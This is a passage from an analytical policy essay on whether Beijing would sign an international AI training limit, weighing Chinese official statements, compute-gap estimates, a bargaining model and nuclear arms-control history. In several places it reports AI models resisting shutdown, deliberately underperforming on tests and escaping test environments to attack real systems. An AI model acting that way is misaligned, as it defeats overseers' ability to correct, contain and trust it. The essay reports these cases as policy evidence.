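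This is a good reason to keep the unitary model for the decision to sign. The older theory is consistent with it, because that theory described authority below the top leaders. Lieberthal and Lampton found that even in the 1980s nobody seriously questioned the top leaders' right to decide as they saw fit, and no institutional rule prevented them from doing so. If Xi wanted a compute cap, the NDRC or Alibaba probably couldn't stop him from agreeing to one.

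The bureaucracy would still have to carry out the agreement. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Beyond Fragmentation* calls the present arrangement "flexible authoritarianism". The leadership sets broad goals, and state bodies have some freedom in pursuing them, within unwritten limits that everyone understands. Officials who believed Xi had signed mainly to gain time would interpret a cap loosely, and they might be right about his motive.

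China's commitments so far have hardly tested whether accepting limits on AI takes one leader's choice or a bureaucratic process. Neither the Lima statement on nuclear weapons nor Xi's sentence about AI at the Shenzhen meeting required a ministry to write a rule. After the Shenzhen meeting, Wu Xinbo, a dean at Fudan University, told Global Times that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. According to the Singapore news site AsiaOne, Bessent said Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If Xi did agree, the PLA would have to turn that into orders. In a July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi had also called for measures against loss of control. One contributor to a DigiChina forum on the speech was waiting to see whether it would lead to more safety research or tighter regulation.

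The two models also lead to different responses to a violation. Suppose American intelligence discovered a training run above the cap in a provincial data centre. On the unitary model, Beijing has broken its word, while on the bureaucratic model, a company and a local government may have deceived Beijing as well. But a government that had ordered the run could also blame local officials. Under Plan A, each country can destroy the other's computing power, so an American president who assumed Xi controlled every data centre in China might retaliate for a run Xi knew nothing about.

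## How China's leadership describes the risk from AI

In Plan A, China's leaders worry, much as Americans do, that AI is moving too fast, disrupting society and possibly endangering humanity. In *AI 2027*, the General Secretary fears both misaligned AI and an American attempt to overthrow his government. Chinese officials discuss four dangers that these stories tend to merge: loss of human control over AI, threats to the party's rule and social order, lost jobs and wasted investment, and falling behind the United States. An official who worries about unemployment and one who worries about losing control of AI may both call for safer AI, but only the second has much reason to want a treaty that limits training.

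### Loss of control, from 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse" and that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". Three months later China published the Global AI Governance Initiative, Xi's general proposal for governing AI. In the passage quoted in MIRI's memo, the Foreign Ministry supports using AI to prevent AI risks and holding discussions at the United Nations about a new international institution. That language is general enough to be consistent with any of the four fears.

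TC260, the standards committee under the cyberspace regulator (CAC), has been more specific about the risk. It wrote its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to put Xi's Initiative into practice, and China Media Project (2024) noted that the framework's risks included AI becoming autonomous and trying to seize control from people. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, traces how the wording changed. In 2024 TC260 could not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In 2025 it added that a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence might come first, and it made preventing loss of control one of its principles.

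In 2025, Xi emphasised development. At a Politburo study session that April, he called for mobilising resources nationwide, self-reliance and putting applications first, according to Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy, orderly development of AI* (2025). He also wanted AI to develop in a safe direction, but did not explain what would make it unsafe. China's July Action Plan, reproduced in full in Xinhua's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), first describes AI's unprecedented opportunities, then its unprecedented risks.

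Xi went further in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, saying in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026) that AI must always be under human control and that governments should "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". In the official English version, the sentence before the one about loss of control begins "With AI advancing at a staggering speed", which could sound like a complaint about the speed. In the Chinese text, Xi says in a single sentence that the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the safeguards. He was asking for safeguards that keep up with development, not for slower development. Elsewhere in the speech he compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with "both speed and stability".

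Xi's term for loss of control, *shikong*, also covers more than the rogue superintelligence in the scenarios. In May 2026 the CAC and two other agencies had listed "operational loss of control" among the risks of AI agents, and asked developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. An agent that deletes the wrong files would count. Xi did not specify how serious a failure he meant.

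TC260 released the third version of its framework on 14 September 2026. It developed the framework with research institutes and companies under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) begins with a sentence taken almost word for word from Xi's speech, then goes further than he did. It discusses automated cyberattacks and their effects on the physical world, then says that AI already shows a self-accelerating trend of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems make themselves more capable. It calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed human control. According to MIRI, the framework also lists deception and disobedience as risks and covers reports of models that resisted shutdown, broke out of containment or deliberately did badly on tests.

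In two years, TC260 went from being unable to rule out this development to believing it has begun. The same mechanism produces the intelligence explosion in *AI 2027*. But the passage comes from a standards committee, and no Politburo member has repeated it in the speeches and statements discussed here.

### Party rule and social order

In a 2025 commentary on the CAC's website, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab wrote that the second framework protects national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, China Daily reported. American writers usually treat human survival separately from the other two, but Chinese officials can pursue all three as part of AI safety.

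Control of information has been part of Beijing's view of AI risk from the start. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that the second framework put more emphasis on loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, while the party remained as focused on content as before. Providers of generative AI must uphold "core socialist values", and tests of leading Chinese models have found systematic restrictions on subjects such as Tiananmen, Taiwan and Xi. The human rights researcher Yaqiu Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, concludes that ideological control and regime security are central to Beijing's idea of AI safety.

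If she is right, American and Chinese negotiators could agree that AI must be safe and controllable while disagreeing about who should control it and for what purpose. Beijing can censor Chinese chatbots without a treaty. It would need American cooperation only against foreign threats to its rule, such as the AI-assisted overthrow that the General Secretary fears in *AI 2027*.

### Jobs, wasted money and the Chinese sceptics

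Xi told his Shanghai audience to take AI's "inherent and secondary risks" seriously. TC260 uses the same terms to classify risks and counts harm to employment as a secondary risk, according to China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026). Xi may therefore have had unemployment in mind, although he did not mention it.

Other prominent Chinese figures openly express doubts about AI. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) collects those of economists, scientists and officials. Cai Fang, a labour economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, says technological progress has no trickle-down effect on employment. Huang Yiping of Peking University fears that unmanned factories will leave workers without a stable income. A Chinese court has since ruled that a company could not legally dismiss an employee on the grounds that AI had taken his job.

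A second group worries about waste. Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of the industry ministry, warns that local governments could create severe overcapacity by blindly subsidising new industries. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences says the provinces don't all need to build the same things, and expects bad debts if they do. Xi shares at least some of this concern. At a conference on cities in July 2025, he complained that officials always proposed the same few kinds of project, including AI and computing power, and asked whether every province should be developing them. He objected to the duplication, which Beijing could reduce by coordinating the provinces, as it has since tried to do with the national computing network.

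The sceptics also question what the technology can do. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, says heavy investment in AI has not raised productivity across the economy. Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, said in April 2025 that large models were overhyped and still far from being real tools of production. Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build artificial general intelligence, still pursues that goal but doubts the current method, and complains that excitement about large models has pushed basic research aside.

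Fu goes too far in calling scepticism about large models the prevailing consensus. The survey he relies on predates China's first chatbot, as he acknowledges, and most of the other remarks are from 2025 or earlier. TC260 now describes AI as moving from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so Sun may have changed his mind about its usefulness. Better models would not resolve the complaints about waste and would make the worries about jobs more serious.

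These doubts do little to support the scenarios. Beijing can cancel redundant data centres without asking Washington for anything in return. An official who thinks AI is overhyped also has less reason to fear that an American lead of a few months will be fatal.

### Falling behind the United States

In public, Chinese leaders talk about self-reliance at home and fairness abroad, and seldom say that they are afraid of losing. Right after telling his audience in Shanghai to keep AI under human control, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. He did not name the United States, but Beijing has long made this complaint about American export controls. He also warned against "new historical injustice" and said that AI should not be a solo performance by one country. Fortune (2026) quotes a conference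 attendee who took the speech to mean that China would not let America monopolise the technology.

Since then, Chinese officials have been more direct about the danger from American models. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. Earlier that month, Wang Lihong of the CAC had called for particular vigilance over frontier models that escape their test environments and attack real systems. OpenAI's agents had done this to Hugging Face in July. A Chinese official can therefore fear both loss of control and American superiority, because an escaped American model could damage a Chinese hospital or power grid. These statements are probably the strongest official support for the combination of motives in Plan A, although Chen's answer to the danger was to strengthen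 China's own AI security.

### Which statements cost Beijing anything

A statement is weak evidence of what a government believes if the government could easily make it without meaning it. It is stronger evidence if it commits the government to something an insincere one would want to avoid, such as delaying a profitable product or giving foreigners a way to catch it cheating.

By this test, Xi's Shanghai speech is weak evidence that Beijing is sincere. A government that only wanted to slow the Americans down, or to appeal to developing countries, could have given the same speech. Xi also used it to promote a new Chinese-led AI organisation and offer developing countries 5,000 training places. The Foreign Ministry's statement of 15 September is even weaker evidence, because the spokesman, answering questions about American researchers' warnings, mostly repeated Xi's sentence about loss of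 control, as PTI's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks To Humanity* (2026) shows.

Xi's statements can matter inside the Chinese system even when they commit him to little, because officials can cite them in support of their own proposals. TC260, for example, built its preface around his questions about AI. This gives researchers who study loss of control some political protection, but it does not require any company to change what it builds.

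The framework is somewhat better evidence. It is not mandatory, but the legal scholar Wen Yuheng told Chinese state television that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise companies. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the CAC has become cautious about new binding laws and keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. TC260 published the third version in Chinese and English ten days before Xi met Trump at the White House, so it presumably expected foreign readers too.

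Binding rules are harder to dismiss, and the clearest example is from 2023. Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules on generative AI, then released several major products once the rules took effect in August. The rules dealt heavily with what chatbots might say, so the episode shows that Beijing would accept a real delay in an important industry to control information. It is much weaker evidence that Beijing would do the same to guard against rogue AI. An early draft of a later testing standard mentioned long-term risks such as AI deception and biological weapons, but the first draft of the more authoritative national version left them out.

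China may be moving from speeches about AI risk to binding rules. It has begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, says would be the first in the world. If the final text requires companies to prove that they can stop an agent, and regulators hold back products that fail, Beijing will have given up some commercial benefit to prevent loss of control. Regulators already have a Chinese case to consider. In August 2026, according to researchers, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. If regulators delayed Moonshot's next model for that reason, it would be better evidence of how seriously Beijing takes the risk than another speech.

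### How MIRI chose its quotations

MIRI set out to show that Chinese figures want to coordinate on AI, so the material it quotes is likely to favour that view. Its quotation from TC260's preface is accurate and important, but the text surrounding its quotations in the original documents complicates its case.

MIRI quotes Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control" but ends the quotation just before he objects to overstretching national security. It also omits his advice to seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to develop the technology. It cites TC260's warning about recursive self-improvement, but not the principle on the next page that promoting AI innovation is the "first priority" and preventing risks is the starting point and aim of governance. An opponent of a deal could use the same two documents to write an equally accurate memo of unpromising signals.

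In the memo's July 2026 version, MIRI introduced Xi's remark by saying he had warned that AI could escape human control. By October it had removed that description and quoted him without it. The change is small but correct, because a leader can order precautions against an event without predicting it.

Most of the official statements in the memo also call for United Nations rules or broad international consensus. Only the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons restricts a particular use of AI, and none of the statements includes an offer to cap the training of Chinese models. The memo is good evidence that Chinese officials can discuss loss of control in public without embarrassment, but it contains little evidence about the terms Beijing would accept. Being able to discuss the risk publicly would make it easier for Beijing to explain a deal to its own people.

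### Whether Beijing expects superintelligence soon

China's motive in Plan A depends on its leaders believing that AI will soon improve so fast that a lead of a few months could decide everything. In his Shanghai speech, Xi instead compared AI with the steam engine, electricity and the internet, called it a new engine of growth, and said it should be a "trusted tool for humanity". His promises for the next five years included application centres and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Xi may privately believe that superintelligence is imminent, but the speech doesn't show that he does.

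Reuters similarly judges that Chinese policymakers in general have treated AI as powerful but governable through standards, regulation and state oversight. Tse thinks Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. But two governments that agree on the dangers will not make the same sacrifices to avoid them if one expects the worst within three years and the other expects it in the distant future.

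TC260's preface is the best evidence that China's leaders expect an intelligence explosion. The committee thinks recursive self-improvement has started, and it wrote the preface under the guidance of the agency that regulates Chinese AI. However, it gives no date and asks for attention and vigilance, which is a mild response to an expected intelligence explosion. China's leaders might also hide such a belief, since announcing it could frighten the public or show Washington how badly they wanted a deal. Publicly, they take loss of control seriously enough to plan for it but have not adopted the scenarios' timetable. The shift in TC260's language between 2024 and 2026 makes it easier to imagine the leaders changing their minds than it was when Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027*.

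### What an economic view of AI would lead Beijing to seek

The United States would have to do different things to address each of the four fears. The terms in the table are inferences from the statements above, and no Chinese official has set out terms like them.

| Danger | What Beijing can do alone | What it would need from Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Test and restrict Chinese models | Restraint on American models and prompt warning of accidents |
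| Threats to party rule and social order | Censor models and ban harmful products | A promise not to use AI for subversion or sabotage in China |
| Job loss and wasted investment | Protect workers and coordinate the provinces | Very little |
| Falling behind | Build chips and data centres | Access to technology, or a limit on the American lead |

Leaders who saw AI mainly as an economic tool would judge a proposed limit by how much it would slow growth. They could accept incident warnings, shared testing methods and action against criminals who misuse AI, because none of these would keep AI out of factories or offices. They might also accept a ceiling on training well above what Chinese companies currently use. They would have strong reasons to reject the much lower ceiling in the 2025 draft treaty and to resist any rule that interfered with the AI Plus plan.

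Plan A would be a harder choice for China's leaders. They would welcome its shared research and the time it gives Chinese companies to catch up. But the plan's monitored growth zones make sense only to a government that fears explosive growth in its rival's economy. Leaders who expected AI to add a percentage point or two to annual growth would probably regard the zones as another American attempt to hold China back.

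## Whether falling behind makes a state readier to accept limits

A Chinese leader who thinks superintelligence is a long way off may still hate coming second to the United States. Plan A relies largely on that feeling to get China to sign an agreement. Some Americans who oppose any concession to China also rely on it, and they want to put China further behind before they negotiate. Both approaches assume that a government that is behind will bargain, but in the history of arms control some such governments have refused.

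### The weakness argument

The argument has four premises:

- China's leaders know that their country is behind in AI.
- They expect it to stay behind or to fall further back.
- They fear what a country with much better AI could do to them.
- They think the deal on offer is better than losing the race.

All four have to be true. A leader who expects to catch up will wait, and one who can live with second place has little reason to seek a deal. One of Plan A's authors wrote in his reply to the review *Is it Actually a Deal?* that, as a general rule, the side that is falling behind has more reason to want a deal than the side in the lead. He added that an American wish for a deal would become more plausible if China caught up. By the same rule, as China falls further behind, it has more reason to ask for a deal but Washington has less reason to offer one.

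Chinese companies supply the best evidence that China knows it is behind. McGuire notes that they and Chinese officials have repeatedly called American export controls the biggest constraint on the country's AI. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by the American AI company Anthropic, cites executives at leading Chinese developers who worry that a shortage of compute will leave them further behind. One executive at a large Chinese cloud company said that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter controls, so it has reason to quote such remarks, and the executives have reason to exaggerate because they want the chips. Still, none of the people quoted claims that China is level with the United States.

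The evidence that Beijing fears falling behind is weaker. Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve artificial general intelligence. A government that mainly wants to spread AI through its economy could treat a lag of several months as a nuisance. Plan A predicts that the Communist Party will change its mind once the stakes become obvious. Friedman objects that this treats disagreement as ignorance. In his view, Chinese leaders could fully understand the dangers and still prefer weaker AI under their own control to stronger AI run through an international consortium.

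### Two plans that rely on the same motive

Plan A offers China an enforced tie. Forethought, a research group broadly sympathetic to the plan, gives the scenario's compute figures in its critique *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*. Before the deal, the United States has 80% of the world's compute, China has 8% and everyone else has 12%. By 2040 the shares are 35%, 20% and 45%. China's compute therefore rises from a tenth of America's to more than half, and China also gets the shared research.

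McGuire, writing before the May 2026 summit, wanted to do nearly the opposite. He thinks the fear of falling further behind drives Chinese policy far more than the fear of terrorists with dangerous models. He considers an effective agreement unattainable as long as China believes it can catch up and doesn't expect punishment for cheating. He sees three ways to change this:

- Washington could loosen its export controls, let China catch up, and hope that it would then keep an agreement and not use its new AI against the United States.
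- Washington could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating.
- Washington could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the loopholes in its export controls. Chinese companies can still buy some American chips, rent others through the cloud, smuggle them through third countries, or use American machinery to make their own.

McGuire favours maximum pressure on China, which he estimates could extend the American lead in AI from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that Beijing would then see American AI as a profound threat and would welcome talks that placed even modest constraints on it. He expects that China would have little leverage in those talks but would keep its promises, because better American AI would detect cheating. In the meantime, he would allow a dialogue on safety that excluded export controls.

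Both plans therefore depend on China feeling that it is losing. Plan A would then offer it a route to the frontier, while McGuire would push it further behind and then offer it much less.

Anthropic takes a position close to McGuire's. It wants the United States and its allies to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and it believes talks with China on AI safety are most likely to succeed when that lead is large. It says little about why Beijing would be more cooperative then. Its stronger argument is that companies rush their releases and governments hesitate to regulate when the race is close, which could be true even if China never signed an agreement. Anthropic also thinks a lead would help democracies obtain "favorable terms" from authoritarian states. Terms that suit Washington better will usually suit Beijing less, so although the lead gives China a reason to negotiate, it could also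 reduce what China would gain from a deal.

### Why a trailing state might refuse

Critics of the idea that weakness makes a state readier to accept limits reply that a state will not sign a treaty that keeps it behind. According to Friedman, Beijing would see a deal that preserved a decisive American advantage more as containment enforced by technology than as arms control. Better monitoring would not help, because verifying American compliance would not make the terms equal.

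Friedman also thinks the concessions most likely to attract China are the ones Washington is most likely to reject. Forethought's critique, for example, accepts Plan A's basic logic but lists the strengthening of China as a major concern, since China might win the race if the deal collapsed. It calls for versions that keep more of the present balance of power. Washington would be more likely to accept such a version, but China would have much less reason to sign it.

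McGuire accepts part of this objection, saying that China will not bargain while it thinks it can catch up. VOA reports that he repeated the point at a panel after the September summit, saying China was still close enough to believe it could. He proposes to destroy that belief, but a lead that looks decisive in Washington may not look decisive to Chinese leaders.

The reviewer in *Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that falling behind in AI might not make China readier to accept limits. China already leads the United States in making electric cars, batteries, solar panels, industrial robots, power plants and older types of chip. The reviewer doubts that a few bad years in AI would convince such a confident country that it needed one of the most invasive deals in history to avoid ruin. Chinese leaders could easily see advanced chips as another industry in which China will take the lead after a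 late start.

McGuire's essay also leaves out what China might do while the gap widens. A government that expects to be much weaker in two years has a reason to negotiate now, but the same reason to take risks, as China's leaders do in *AI 2027*.

### How far behind China was in 2026

Published estimates differ so much that officials in Beijing could find support for either confidence or worry. Futurism, a technology news site, reported a Stanford University comparison based on Arena, a ranking of model quality. The Russian business magazine Inc. reported an evaluation by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) covered a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis based on a set of tests called LiveBench. The most pessimistic recent account of China's position is Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions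 are under threat as models may fall behind*, from late November, which also cites estimates by Mozilla and Epoch AI.

| Date in 2026 | What was compared | Chinese lag | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Best models on Arena | 2.7% | Futurism |
| April | DeepSeek V4 Pro and leading American models, by NIST | About 8 months | Inc. |
| May | The two countries' AI in general | 8 months | McGuire |
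| September | Open-weight models and the frontier, by Mozilla | 3–6 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Early October | Best models on LiveBench | 3%, down from 9% in May | The Business Times |
| Autumn | GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, by Epoch AI | 6–7 months | Tom's Hardware |
| Late November | Best public models on the Artificial Analysis index | 47 points against 65 | Tom's Hardware |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. On LiveBench, DeepSeek's model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4, though only three of the top 15 models were Chinese. When the leading models already answer most questions correctly, a large difference in ability can produce a small difference in score. The Artificial Analysis index shows a gap of 28%, but its compilers had recently added tests on which Chinese models do worse. American developers had also released stronger models since September.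 Bloomberg Intelligence's analyst warned that such rankings shift.

A lag of a given number of months also matters more when progress is faster. McGuire regards AI models as the most powerful hacking weapons ever made and says their capability doubles every four months. At that rate, his eight-month gap is two doublings, or a factor of four, while a gap of 18 to 24 months would be a factor of roughly 23 to 64. "Capability" is too vague for these multiples to be exact, but they explain why he thinks an extra year of lead could change Beijing's mind.

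Estimates of the compute gap agree more closely once the chips China makes are separated from the chips it can use. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire estimates that China will produce about 2% as much as all American firms in 2026. Chinese companies can use much more than China produces because they also buy, rent and smuggle foreign chips. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, assumes a tenfold American advantage, as do Plan A's figures for the period before the deal. Anthropic cites a study that puts the advantage at about 11 times if Washington tightens its controls. Foreign chips account for most of the difference between 2% and 10%, and McGuire wants to cut off China's access to them.

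Washington has begun to do this. According to Tom's Hardware, the Commerce Department has tightened its rules on renting computing power to Chinese companies from data centres elsewhere in Asia, and Z.ai has reportedly delayed its releases as a result. American developers have also made it harder for Chinese developers to train models on the outputs of American ones, a practice known as distillation. The lag could now reach nine months, according to Tom's Hardware. If McGuire is right, Beijing should become readier to bargain as the restrictions take effect. China's account of the Shenzhen summit showed no sign of that, although the restrictions have had little time to work. DeepSeek is responding by adapting its software to Huawei's chips.

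The Chinese public has heard a more optimistic account. On 9 October the state newspaper's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) cited an American financial firm's estimate that the gap was around 3%, the lowest on record, and reported that other Chinese developers were increasingly matching DeepSeek's advances. A state newspaper would print good news whatever the leadership privately believed, but an official could still cite the figure to argue against a deal.

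### A worked example

A toy model can separate the effect of weakness from the effect of the terms. Suppose that ending the race ahead is worth 1 to Beijing and ending behind is worth 0. Four more numbers describe the choice:

- *q* is the chance that China overtakes the United States if both keep racing.
- *r* is the chance that racing ends in a catastrophe, which is also worth 0.
- *s* is the value to Beijing of the position that a deal secures, between 0 and 1.
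- *c* is the chance that somebody breaks the deal, in which case it is worth 0.

Racing is then worth *q*(1 − *r*), and a deal is worth *s*(1 − *c*). The figures below are invented, and *r* is 0.1 throughout. The close rival has a 60% chance of overtaking, and the distant one has a 20% chance. A freeze at the current gap is worth less to the distant rival because it would stay further behind. A deal with the distant rival is also more likely to break, because a leader that is far ahead has less to fear from abandoning it.

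| | Racing | Freeze at the current gap | Parity deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close rival (*q* = 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.9 = **0.54** | 0.5 × 0.8 = **0.40** | 0.7 × 0.8 = **0.56** |
| Distant rival (*q* = 0.2) | 0.2 × 0.9 = **0.18** | 0.2 × 0.6 = **0.12** | 0.7 × 0.6 = **0.42** |

Both rivals reject the freeze and accept parity, but the distant rival prefers parity to racing by a much wider margin than the close rival, which barely prefers it.

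Beijing should sign when *s* is greater than *q*(1 − *r*)/(1 − *c*). This minimum is 0.54/0.8, or 0.675, for the close rival and 0.18/0.6, or 0.30, for the distant rival. Weakness lowers the minimum a state will accept by more than half in this example, but the freeze still fails because what it offers falls by a larger proportion, from 0.5 to 0.2. Weakness makes a deal more likely only if the terms do not worsen along with it.

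McGuire could answer that the distant rival needs only a little more than a freeze to accept a deal. If American monitoring made the deal as reliable for the distant rival as for the close one, with *c* at 0.2, the freeze would be worth 0.16 to the distant rival, compared with 0.18 for racing. A small concession would make up the difference, and the "modest constraints" on American AI that he mentions might be enough. However, better American AI mainly stops China from cheating. Beijing would also worry about American cheating, and a longer American lead doesn't protect it from that.

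Plan A has a different weakness, the risk that its agreement fails. Friedman reports that its authors put the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. With *c* at 0.48, parity is worth 0.7 × 0.52, or about 0.36. The distant rival would still sign, but the close rival would not, because racing is worth 0.54 to it. On these numbers Plan A works only if Beijing sees itself as a distant rival, and the measures of 2026 allow it to see itself as a close one.

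Fear of the technology can lead a state to accept limits when being behind does not. If the close rival thought the chance of catastrophe was above one in three, racing would be worth less than 0.40 to it, and it would accept even the freeze. So it matters a great deal whether Chinese leaders believe the warnings about loss of control or only repeat them.

The example treats a broken deal as worthless, which is a harsh assumption. According to Forethought, a collapse could leave China much better placed than before, with the latest algorithms and far more compute. But if the two sides carried out Plan A's mutual destruction of compute, each would be left with the chips it had kept in storage, at the old ratio of ten to one in America's favour. China would keep what it had learned but lose its gains in compute. If the Americans broke the deal first, Beijing would have to decide whether to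 retaliate, knowing that the exchange would restore the old ratio.

The example also assumes that second place is as bad as a catastrophe, and the scenarios nearly do the same. A leader who could tolerate second place would have less to gain by winning and more to lose in a catastrophe, so he would accept a freeze more readily. The fear of American domination that is supposed to lead China to negotiate also makes it harder for China to accept anything less than a tie.

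### Japan and the Soviet Union as trailing powers

Japan's acceptance of the Washington Naval Treaty in 1922 is the best historical support for the idea that a weaker power will accept unequal limits. The treaty fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers wanted at least 70% of the American figure, but Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, judged that Japan could not afford a building race with a much richer country. American codebreakers had read Japan's telegrams and knew it would settle for 60% if pressed, so the American negotiators held out for that.

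In return, the Americans and the British promised not to build new fortifications on most of their islands in the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet much safer near home. In the toy model, this promise raised *s*. The treaty limited battleships for more than a decade, but many Japanese naval officers never stopped resenting the ratio. Japan gave notice of withdrawal in 1934 and was free of the limits by the end of 1936.

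The Soviet Union was much further behind in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, and it rejected the American proposal for limits, known as the Baruch Plan. Under the plan, an international authority would control all dangerous atomic work and inspect every country, and no government could veto punishment for violations. The United States would give up its own bombs only after these controls were working. Moscow wanted to ban atomic bombs and destroy the existing ones first. The American sequence would have required the Soviet Union to stop before it knew how to build a bomb, while the United States kept its own for an unspecified time.

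Stalin also had good reason to think that he could catch up. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and his spies had supplied detailed information from inside the American one. American intelligence had thought 1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. McGuire's plan depends on Beijing concluding that it cannot catch up, and in this case the United States badly underestimated what the trailing state could do.

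McGuire draws a different lesson from the Cold War, pointing out that American and Soviet negotiators achieved nothing substantial on nuclear weapons until the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Within nine months they had agreed on a hotline and a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. The Soviet Union was well behind in long-range missiles at the time, so the test ban is an example of a trailing state accepting a limit. But the ban allowed both countries to keep testing underground, so it did little to stop Moscow from catching up. The crisis also left Soviet leaders determined never to back down from weakness again, and they spent the rest of the decade building missiles.

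The Soviet Union agreed to limit its intercontinental missiles only after it had caught up with the United States. In 1967 President Johnson pressed the Soviet premier to limit missile defences, without success. Formal talks began in November 1969, as the Soviet Union was drawing level in land-based intercontinental missiles. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) ended in 1972 with an interim agreement that let the Soviet Union keep about 1,600 of these missiles and the United States 1,054. The Americans had more bombers and were ahead in fitting several warheads to one missile, so each side could believe it was not behind.

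SALT I also included the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which is better evidence for the weakness argument. American radar and computing were superior, and Soviet leaders had reason to fear a race in missile defences. They accepted strict limits on such defences, but the limits were the same for both countries. The Soviet Union expected to fall behind and signed because the treaty cancelled the American advantage, which is close to what Plan A would offer China.

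### China's record on nuclear treaties

China was much weaker than the two superpowers throughout the Cold War, and it stayed out of their main nuclear agreements. It denounced the 1963 test ban as a fraud intended to preserve their monopoly, and tested its first bomb in October 1964. It attacked the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 on similar grounds, and joined in 1992, after nearly three decades as a nuclear power. The treaty counts countries that tested a weapon before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so China joined as one of the countries it favours.

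The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is harder to explain this way. China signed it after 45 tests, when the United States had carried out more than a thousand, so the ban preserved a large American advantage in test data. China kept testing until two months before it signed, which suggests that it first finished the work it considered essential. Neither country has ratified the treaty. The treaty is the best example of China accepting a limit while it was behind, but China gave up tests it could by then do without. A cap on AI training would stop work that Chinese companies still need to catch up.

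China has firmly refused to limit the size of its nuclear arsenal. In 2019 and 2020 the Trump administration pressed it to join nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, who then headed arms control at the Foreign Ministry, replied that China would happily take part if the United States came down to China's level. He was in effect offering parity, but at a level he knew Washington would reject, so he risked nothing by offering it. Independent estimates have since put China's stockpile at about 600 warheads, roughly double the 2020 figure, against some 3,700 for the United States. China is building quickly while refusing a cap, as we would expect if the rival argument were right.

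Beijing restated this position in November 2025, in its first white paper on arms control in twenty years. It called on the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first, and described China's own forces as the minimum its security requires. It also said that AI, outer space and cyberspace need international rules. If Chinese negotiators applied the nuclear principle to AI, they would ask the country with ten times the compute to cut first. Plan A would partly meet that demand, but McGuire's proposal would not.

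McGuire attributes some of Beijing's reluctance to the lack of anything like the Cuban missile crisis in China's history, and he also draws on Chinese military writing about arms control. His account of that history omits 1969, when Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border. Moscow then hinted that it might attack China's nuclear sites, and much of the Chinese leadership left Beijing that October for fear of a strike. Although China was frightened and much weaker than the Soviet Union, it did not seek a treaty to limit weapons. It opened border talks with Moscow, moved closer to the United States as a counterweight, and kept building bombs.

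These nuclear cases may understate how much falling behind in AI would push China to accept limits. For decades Beijing could tolerate a huge American lead in warheads because a small force that might survive an attack was enough to deter one. Plan A assumes that no similarly modest level of AI would keep a country safe, since a rival a few months ahead could go on to dominate every other country. If Chinese leaders came to agree, they would have a stronger reason to bargain than they ever had over nuclear weapons. If they instead think that good AI of their own and a nuclear deterrent would protect them from better American AI, they can stay behind for years without needing a deal.

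## What Beijing would probably want in exchange

A government that can do without a deal can demand a lot in return for agreeing to one. No Chinese official has publicly said what would persuade Beijing to limit Chinese AI, so the best guide is what Beijing has asked Washington for in other negotiations.

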